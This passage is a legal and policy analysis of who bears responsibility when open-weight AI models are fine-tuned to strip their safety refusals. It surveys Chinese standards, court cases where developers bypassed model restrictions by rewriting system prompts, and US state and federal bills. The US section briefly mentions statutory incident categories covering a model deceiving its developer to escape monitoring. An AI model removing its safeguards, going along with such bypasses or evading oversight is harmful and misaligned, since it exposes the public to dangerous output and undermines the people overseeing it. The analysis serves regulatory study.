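Providers also may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. Fine-tuning on the openly harmful examples from the 2023 experiments would itself breach the standard, whatever the altered model went on to produce.

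The standard's test of risky questions applies to the model's own output, before any other software processes it, so a company cannot pass by putting a good filter in front of a model that answers everything. Providers must also screen what users type, suspend those who keep entering illegal material and employ enough people to monitor the service. The app firm in the poisoning case ran no filter, so it would have failed the screening requirement whatever model it used. The EU's AI Act has no comparable duty for an ordinary chatbot.

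These tests would also help catch accidental damage. The maker of the school chatbot would have to count refusals before launch and would probably notice that the model refused less often. But the pass mark allows a margin of only five percentage points, and in the Canadian experiments compliance varied by up to nine points with the random seed alone. The same fine-tuning job could therefore pass with one seed and fail with another.

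A provider whose service is already running must repeat its internal safety assessment after "important" updates to the model. The standard doesn't define "important" or tie it to computing power, so a few hours of fine-tuning that removed most refusals could easily qualify. Article 17 of the Measures also requires providers to file changes to their algorithms.

The choice of risks is less reassuring. The standard lists 31, including subversion, discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. The list doesn't mention chemical weapons, biological weapons or malware, although its headings for terrorism, violence and danger to health would cover some requests about them. The 2024 document included an instruction for providers to watch for these dangers, but it was in the general provisions and had no test attached. The questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the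 17 risks under two headings, socialist values and discrimination. A fine-tuner who removed only the refusals about malware might still pass, though most known removal methods are not that selective.

It is hard to tell how strictly officials enforce all this. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. But *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported in July that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules. That total covers many kinds of violation and doesn't show how many involved a stripped model.

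### Someone who only publishes the weights

The Measures cover people who provide a service that generates content. The programmer in the poisoning case uploaded model weights, which generate nothing until someone else downloads and runs them. On the most natural reading, the Measures therefore impose no duties on the programmer or on an original developer that only publishes its weights.

A regulator could try to stretch the definition. Article 22 mentions programmable interfaces and ends with "etc.", which leaves room for other ways of providing a service. But Article 2 exempts organisations that develop the technology without serving the domestic public, which weighs against a broader reading.

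The gap is narrower for large Chinese developers than for the programmer. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but also run chatbots for the Chinese public, so they have to test the models behind those chatbots. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud division both helped draft the 2025 standard. If a developer publishes the same model that it uses in its chatbot, people abroad who download the model also get the refusals that the developer trained into it partly to satisfy Chinese regulators.

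However, the standard doesn't require those refusals to survive fine-tuning, so a Chinese developer can meet it with refusals that a stranger could easily remove. A provider must watch for malicious inputs and check for backdoors, such as the secret phrase in the 2023 experiments, but it doesn't have to test what happens when someone else retrains the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to run such tests on their most capable models.

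Running a model on the user's own device does not by itself exempt a company from the rules. For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard requires the provider to have users activate the service through an official channel, include a module that reviews the output and keeps logs, and send updates when the device is online. In July 2026 the regulator announced that seven such services on phones had completed their filing, according to Merits & Tree. These duties work because a phone maker is a known company with a continuing connection to its customers. The programmer has no official channel and no way to update the copies.

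The Interim Measures also do not cover people who download the stripped model for private use or foreign companies that serve only foreign customers. This limitation is substantial because other people have published many derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If a firm in Spain sells an app built on one of these derivatives to Spanish users, the Measures place no duty on the firm, the modifier or Alibaba.

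### New rules since 2025

None of the newer texts clearly fills the gap. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, has a clause on AI safety and development, which Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reported after the vote in October 2025. The clause covers what the state should support and supervise, but does not assign responsibility for altered models. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is guidance with no enforceable duties.

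Two sets of measures followed in April 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the first as special rules for AI services that imitate people and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. These rules have applied since July 15. The second set requires ethics reviews and turns general principles into procedures that officials can check. A companion app built on a stripped model would now have to follow the first set, but responsibility would again fall on the service's operator.

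China still has no general AI law, as its highest court (最高人民法院) noted in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The state planning agency said in July 2026 it was speeding up work on one. Until a law exists, much depends on how courts apply older statutes.

### Prison sentences for overriding a model's restrictions

The best-known criminal case concerns Alien Chat, a companion app that two developers and others began building in May 2023 and released that June. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reported that they connected it to an overseas language model without a security assessment or registration. The developers got around the model's restrictions on sexual content by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app sends to a model with each conversation. This was not fine-tuning, because they did not change the model's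 weights, but the effect on users was similar.

Police detained the two men in April 2024 after users complained. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users and 24,000 paying ones. It had collected more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of their 12,495 chats (29 per cent) obscene. Those chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

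In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The court reasoned that by writing and changing the prompts to bypass the model's ethical constraints, they had turned the app into a tool that could keep producing obscene content. One defendant pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer denied that he had meant to build a pornographic chatbot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

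The choice of charge matters for anyone who removes safeguards, because "producing" obscene material means being its author, while "disseminating" it means passing it on. Prosecutors had charged the developers only with dissemination, but the trial court chose production instead, largely because of the rewritten prompts. On December 3, 2026, after two hearings and a debate over whether experts should explain the technology, the appeal court convicted the men of both and left their sentences unchanged (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, Beijing News). Press reports that day did not give the court's reasons for adding dissemination.

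In press accounts of the rulings, neither court held the foreign company behind the model responsible for anything, and the company's restrictions are mentioned only as something the developers defeated.

In a second case, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six people who had used rewritten prompts and other techniques to override a base model's restrictions. Their leader had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. The group launched its service in January 2025 on a platform outside China and produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. More than 9,000 of the 12,500 still images that investigators sampled were obscene. The service earned only about $24,000. The court imposed fines and prison terms of 37 to 46 months, and nobody appealed, according to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026).

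The defendants argued that users had picked the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within the framework the group had built, so the group had real control over the output and had directly caused it. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, explained that a generative model usually has built-in content filters and is not in itself a criminal tool, and that the defendants had made it into one. His explanation is the closest any of these cases comes to addressing the original developer, and it is favourable, though it would help a developer less if the model had shipped without safeguards.

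Zhu also rejected "technical neutrality", the argument that a toolmaker is not responsible for how others use the tool. But she warned against letting the number of images determine the sentence, since AI can easily produce thousands. She thought courts should distinguish public distribution from private exchanges.

The reasoning about control would apply to a firm that strips a model's safeguards and then runs it for customers, but it would be much harder to use against the programmer, who controls nothing after the upload. OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, does mention Chinese convictions of suppliers, who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. But they sold a means of committing a specific crime, whereas the programmer gives away a model that will answer anything and has many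 uses. All these convictions depend on China's obscenity offences, so they would not directly help a prosecutor in a case about poison.

### Ultraman, Medusa and user-made fine-tunes

Chinese civil courts have considered the same chain of companies in copyright disputes. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, compares three rulings on AI images of well-known characters.

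In the first case, which the Guangzhou Internet Court decided on February 8, 2024, the defendant ran a website where users could generate pictures with another company's model, accessed through an API. Users who asked for the Japanese superhero Ultraman got recognisable copies. The court treated the website's operator as a provider under the Interim Measures, ordered it to prevent such images and awarded the rights holder 10,000 yuan. It refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had not trained the model. The rights holder had not sued the supplier, which had trained it. The ruling therefore made the company facing the public responsible for preventing the output, but required no change to the model itself.

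The second ruling, from Hangzhou, involved fine-tuning. The defendant's platform let users upload pictures, train a small add-on to an image model and share it. The add-on, usually called a LoRA, is a file of extra weights that adjusts what the base model produces. Users had made and shared LoRAs that generated Ultraman. CMS's case summary, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, shows that the rights holder sued only the platform. The rights holder won in September 2024, and an appeal court upheld the decision that December.

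The court found that the platform had not created or distributed the images itself but had contributed to the infringement by failing to take reasonable care. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court rejected the platform's "safe harbour" defence, which protects online services that remove infringing material once notified. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan. By analogy, a site that hosts and promotes models whose safeguards have obviously been stripped might also owe some care, although it is harder to tell that a model no longer refuses harmful requests than to recognise Ultraman in an image.

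In the third case, a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district held the modifier liable. A user named Li had trained a LoRA add-on on pictures of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series, and published it on a platform, where other people used it to make near-identical images. In November 2025 the court found that Li had infringed copyright while collecting the pictures and while training, publishing and using the add-on, according to a summary of *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, but the platform paid nothing because it had met its duty to take the material down (OECD, *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*, 2025).

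Li most resembles the programmer in the poisoning case, since both fine-tuned a model and gave it to strangers. But Li was liable for copying somebody's work. A person who trains a model on a few hundred self-written examples of a chatbot agreeing to requests copies nobody's work, so the Medusa ruling is little help to the poisoned neighbour.

### The Supreme People's Court on who pays

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on civil disputes about AI, usually called the Opinions. The court's newspaper, 人民法院报, explains in *以人为本智能向善* (2026) that courts are to require proof of fault unless a statute provides otherwise. If a generative AI service's output violates a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights, the provider must act once that person notifies it, and is liable if it does not. Si Yanli, a senior court official, justified this by pointing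 out that a provider can hardly foresee what users will type or review every result (Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026)).

The app firm may therefore be in a better position in a civil court than before the regulator. It is a producer from the start under the Interim Measures, but under the Opinions it may be able to wait for a complaint before acting. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026) reports that a user who maliciously prompts an AI to produce infringing content is also liable.

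A rule that depends on notice does little for the neighbour, who learned of the chatbot only after the poisoning. The neighbour would do better to argue that the firm was at fault for choosing a model without refusals and running no filter. In copyright cases, the Opinions match responsibility to a party's control and duty of care, and a court that took the same approach to an injury could well find against the firm. The Opinions also cover defective AI products, which may give the neighbour another basis for a claim.

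One article, on open-source software, comes closer than any other Chinese text to dealing with published weights. Courts are to consider the licence and the publisher's safety measures and disclosures, then grant "appropriate" exemptions. Someone who supplies free code modules for AI development and publicly explains their functions and risks may escape liability when another person uses them to infringe. According to the court's commentary, people who give software away owe less care because they earn nothing from it and generally cannot control what others do with it (安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*).

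Several of the most popular Chinese models may not meet the disclosure condition. You Yunting, a lawyer writing in 虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026), checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and a Qwen model. He found standard disclaimers of liability and nothing about functions or dangers. He expects the companies to rewrite their terms and recommends that they list intended uses, known limitations, security risks and prohibited uses. A developer could argue that its model card or technical report meets the condition, since the article does not require the information to be in the licence.

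The exemption also covers "subsequent" developers, which would include the programmer. It depends on disclosing a model's function and risks, but does not require anyone to reduce those risks. A modifier who uploads a stripped model free of charge could therefore arguably strengthen a claim to the exemption by warning clearly that the model will explain how to make poisons. The argument might well fail, because courts are not obliged to grant the exemption, and a court that weighed the programmer's safety measures would find none.

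The exemption may not apply in the poisoning case. The article refers to "code modules", and model weights are not obviously code. The article is also in the intellectual property part of the Opinions, so a judge might not extend it to bodily injury. If the exemption does not apply, the ordinary fault rule would, and the neighbour would have to prove that publishing the weights was careless.

### Censorship among the safeguards

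The first risk listed in the 2025 standard is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others under the same heading include harming the national image and undermining national unity. In its translation of a draft companion standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET says that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as well as protecting people from physical harm.

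A model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the test questions that it should answer, and these must include some on China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. A provider therefore cannot comply simply by making its model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss these subjects while avoiding the prohibited content, which probably takes more training than blanket refusal. A Chinese company that offered the public a model like Perplexity's R1 1776 would probably fail the test because of the changes Perplexity made, which Perplexity regarded as repairs.

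The same rules would thus punish a firm for removing refusals about either nerve agents or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ciel Qi argued that such broad content controls would also narrow the training data and make models less capable. Chinese open-weight models have since come within months of the best closed ones. That prediction therefore looks too pessimistic, although nobody knows how good the same models would be without the controls.

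Her concern about small providers has held up better. She cited an estimate that smaller companies and start-ups made up 44.2 per cent of the Chinese companies that had filed algorithms. Such a firm may know little about the model it has downloaded, yet it has to build a bank of at least 2,000 risky questions, update it monthly and answer for what the model produces. The arrangement benefits the authorities because they always have someone to hold responsible, usually a company with an address in China and a service they can shut down.

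Another country could adopt China's definition of a provider, and the duty to test an altered model before offering it to the public, without the censorship. Both would work equally well with a list of risks limited to weapons, cyberattacks, child abuse material and self-harm. The country would still have to decide what to do about the programmer, because the Chinese rules apply to him only if he runs the model for other people.

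## US safety laws and bills that place duties on the original developer

American lawmakers have mostly placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest models. There is no federal statute, and only California, New York and Illinois have enacted such duties. Their laws require less of the original developer than a California bill that failed in 2024, which would have made developers take care over what other people might do to their models.

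### SB 1047 and derivative models

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties. For a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP, that compute threshold was about 30 per cent of the original training compute, close to the EU's later one-third rule.

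Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. The 10-million-token job in the EU example would have to be about seven million times larger to reach it. Below the threshold, the modifier had no duties as a developer. The bill called most altered copies "covered model derivatives" and required the original developer to consider them in advance.

The bill required the original developer to write a safety protocol before training began, including tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The developer also had to explain how those tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards that would stop both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It could not release the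 model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Critical harm meant a disaster, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so poisoning a single person would not have qualified. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

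Some of the duties covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut those down and had to report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The developer of an open-weight model therefore did not have to be able to shut down the programmer's copy, which would have been impossible. But the duty of care before release also covered derivatives outside the developer's control, so the developer had to meet nearly all of its responsibility for strangers' changes before it published the weights.

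The definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $20 but included one whose weights had been edited directly. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the fine-tuning threshold in FLOP alone, so the legislature may have added the cost condition late and copied it into both definitions by mistake. A court might well have read the definition more broadly, since the developer's tests already had to address safeguard removal.

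The law firm Pillsbury connected the bill to a wider debate about whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers or the ways people use them. Developers of open-weight models could object that the rules on derivatives made them responsible for changes they had not made and could not prevent. If no available safeguard survives fine-tuning, a developer whose model could help someone cause mass casualties might have to keep the weights private or leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data to comply.

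The bill's defenders could answer that it required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own release had not caused or materially enabled. These limits would have protected the developers of most models, but not the developer of a model that was dangerous without its refusals. The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone should publish the weights of such a model.

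After the controversy, state legislators put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed.

### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

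Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that its main addition to the other two states' laws is a requirement for annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

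| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Enforcement from January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

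The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and has annual revenue above $500 million. It must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

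Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments.

Many open-weight models fall outside all of these laws and bills. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, whose safeguards the Financial Times stripped, are below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which is a tenth of the US one. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions.

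### Does a small fine-tune make someone a frontier developer?

Suppose the base model in the poisoning case took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the programmer used another 10¹⁹ to remove its refusals. The altered model is still above the threshold, and fine-tuning is a form of training, so someone could argue that the programmer has trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer.

The answer depends on how the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines two terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing to train it.

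The second definition is more naturally read as counting only the computing that the programmer used, which was a ten-millionth of the threshold. This reading also fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The argument against the programmer is that if the original run counts towards the altered model's total under the first definition, perhaps it also counts towards the total of the person who altered it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that both laws count computing cumulatively but concludes that neither is aimed at small developers.

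If the programmer did count as a frontier developer, California's SB 53 would require them to publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

The ambiguity matters more to a big company. A bank with revenue of $10 billion might download a model above the threshold and fine-tune it for its customers. On the broad reading, the bank would be a large frontier developer and could face penalties if it didn't publish a safety framework. On the better reading, it would have no duties under SB 53, even if the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals.

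The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, match California's. The act also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, so a university lab that strips a model's safeguards to study it should be exempt on either reading. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording leaves a little more room for the broad reading because it lacks California's reference to what the person has used, but a court still seems unlikely to apply it to a short fine-tuning run.

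The better reading also has a weakness, because it may leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes it a frontier model, but the first company never trained a model above the threshold, and the second did not use enough computing itself. The European Commission's April 2025 draft would have covered this kind of split.

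### Modified copies and incident reports

None of the three states adopted SB 1047's category of derivative models. All three require a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a "substantially modified version" of its own model, but not when someone else uploads a modified version to Hugging Face. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

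The original developer may still have to consider copies stripped of their safeguards before it publishes the weights. All three laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, and a catastrophic risk can arise from deployment. A large developer would find it hard to justify ignoring the foreseeable removal of refusals if it planned to release a model that can provide substantive information about biological weapons.

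But the laws let developers decide how to test their models. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York requires any specific test. A company could write a framework under which it tested its models only with their safeguards in place, follow it, and probably comply. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, by contrast, have promised to give their testers a version with the fewest safeguards. The state laws also allow a developer to release a model it considers too risky, unless its own framework forbids it. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has complied, which is a weaker check than deciding whether the model is safe to publish.

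Incident reporting is the other duty that might require a developer to respond to an altered copy. All three states require a report after "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. One victim is enough, so the neighbour's poisoning could qualify.

It is unclear which modifications count as "unauthorized". If the developer published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, the programmer had permission, and the poisoning probably does not count as this kind of incident. If the licence prohibited removing safeguards, the change was arguably unauthorised, and the developer may have to report the death. A developer that tried to prevent the change would then have a duty that a more permissive developer avoids. A customer who uses a closed model's fine-tuning service to strip its safeguards, in breach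 of the service's terms, has arguably made an unauthorised change too.

A second kind of reportable incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, does not depend on permission. If a stripped copy gave someone expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed 60 people, the original developer's release of the weights could have materially contributed to those deaths. The developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so it could still argue that the altered copy was no longer its model. As in the EU, that argument is weak if the programmer's changes were too small to shift responsibility.

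The states also treat "loss of control" of a model as an incident if it causes death or injury. The legislatures probably meant a model acting against its operator's wishes, since the other listed incidents include a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A deliberate release of weights does not fit that meaning well, although a developer does lose control of the weights in the ordinary sense once it publishes them.

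Developers can't report incidents they don't know about. None of the state laws requires developers to search public sites for copies of their models with the safeguards removed, although the EU's code suggests doing so. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state agencies, so the first report could come from a doctor or a police officer.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

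Congress has considered several proposals on frontier AI in 2026, and none is law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed independent verifiers. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions altered models only briefly, in a provision for a Commerce Department centre to write voluntary guidelines on security problems that include "model tampering".

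The draft's definition of a frontier developer requires gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have excluded small fine-tuners such as hobbyists, though the bank in the earlier example might still qualify.

For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. Fine-tuning could count as either development or use, so a state that wanted to require modifiers to test their altered models would have had to argue that its law concerned use. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

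On July 23, 2026, about seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states and also counts later fine-tuning. Its definition of a frontier developer resembles Illinois's and has no minimum revenue.

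The FRONTIER Act gives "substantial modification" almost the opposite role from the one it has in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, where it can move responsibility to the modifier. In the Act, it means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the model's weights or enabling a new way to fine-tune it. The developer must then publish a report on the change, including its risk assessments and their results. A company that had offered a model only through its own servers would therefore have to reassess the risks before publishing the weights. This timing is sensible because it is the developer's last chance to decide against release.

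The bill's incident-reporting rule is broader than the states'. It covers unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights even if no one is hurt, and gives the developer 72 hours to report. If a licence forbade users to remove safeguards, the developer might have to report every "uncensored" copy it found. Thousands of stripped models are already on Hugging Face, so these reports could help the government understand the problem, or make the few important ones hard to find. Developers could also avoid this duty by dropping that ban from their licences.

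The bill's emergency powers cover altered copies more broadly than its other provisions do. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless it said otherwise, the order would also apply to any model someone made by modifying the original's weights, including by fine-tuning.

However, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. It could bind a firm that kept serving a customised version through the developer's platform. The order would formally apply to the programmer's model too, but it probably would not bind him, since he downloaded the weights months earlier and has no connection with the developer.

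### The December 2026 bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison focuses on the companies that develop frontier models and does not discuss fine-tuners.

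Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The draft includes a part on liability.

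Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and Maloy's support makes it the only one with backing from both parties. Hashim mainly objects that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At their 2026 pace, open-weight developers could publish several generations of models in that time.

### Why approval before release is hardest on open weights

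A regulator can reverse its approval of a closed model, because the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall released weights, so the regulator has reason to demand much stronger evidence before approving their release.

The developer of a closed model can also ask the regulator to take refusals, filters and monitoring into account when judging the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can ask for little credit for these safeguards.

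Removing the refusals of the large model in the earlier safety-gap example raises its score on Dombrowski and colleagues' measure of effective dangerous capability from about 0.04 to 0.81. A regulator that set the limit at 0.2 would approve the model as a closed service but reject it as a download. A closed model with a fine-tuning service would score somewhere in between, depending on how well the service screened its customers' work.

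The legal standard therefore matters as much as the approval process. The verifiers in the original FRONTIER Act would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could point to the researchers and small firms that depend on free models, and might win approval on that basis. Those benefits would not count under a fixed safety limit.

Lawmakers writing a licensing law also have to decide how to treat altered versions of approved models. If every fine-tuned copy needed its own approval, thousands of hobbyists and small companies would need licences, most of them for harmless changes. If the first approval covered all later copies, the regulator would in effect be approving models it had never seen. The second approach is more practical, but it makes sense only if the regulator tests the original with its safeguards removed.

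In the 2026 dispute over open weights, Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3 supports caution, while Nathan Lambert thinks the lack of publicly attributed attacks with that model weakens the case for a ban. Safety advocates have nevertheless criticised Anthropic for asking too little of developers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thought that the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

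Lambert's point about the absence of attacks is relevant to the problem's urgency, but it does not address irreversibility. A regulator that waited for a serious attack could still restrict the next model, but the one used in the attack would remain in circulation. The better argument against strict approval rules is that they would work unevenly. The United States can stop an American company from publishing weights much more easily than it can stop Zhipu, and a modifier who could not get an American model would probably download a Chinese one. Approval rules would still reduce the risk if the American model was well ahead of anything else people could download, but they would achieve much less if a comparable Chinese model was already available.

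## US proposals on who pays for harm from a modified model

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would do little for the poisoned neighbour, because any penalties go to the state. An American victim who wants compensation has to sue under tort law, the rules on injuries that state judges have mostly developed case by case. Several bills would change those rules for AI, but they differ on whether someone who removes a model's refusals takes over responsibility from the company that trained it.

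The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that this would work better, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But there are few precedents on who pays when AI causes damage. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. A court hearing a case about a model stripped of its safeguards would have to reason from older cases about machines, guns and books.

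### Negligence, with a criminal between the developer and the victim

To win a negligence claim, the neighbour must show that a defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Judges sometimes test for carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a drifting barge. Under it, skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

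B is the burden of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that leaving some virology papers out of the training data would cost a developer $2 million and cut the chance that a stripped copy contributes to $1 billion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would prevent an average of $5 million in harm, which is more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is careless.

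The app firm does worst on this test. A filter is cheap, the firm chose the model because it refused few requests, and the firm dealt directly with the poisoner. The programmer also created an obvious risk, but the neighbour would have to find him before suing.

The original developer has a better defence. If no refusal training reliably survives fine-tuning, the main precautions left are to filter the training data or keep the weights private. Keeping them private deprives everyone who would have used the model harmlessly, and it prevents little harm if the poison is described in any toxicology textbook. The case for keeping them private is stronger for a model that could guide an attack on a city, because the potential loss is enormous.

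The developer could also argue that the programmer would otherwise have stripped somebody else's model, which may well be true, since thousands of stripped models are online. But a court might give this argument little weight, because every developer could make it, and then none of them would ever be responsible.

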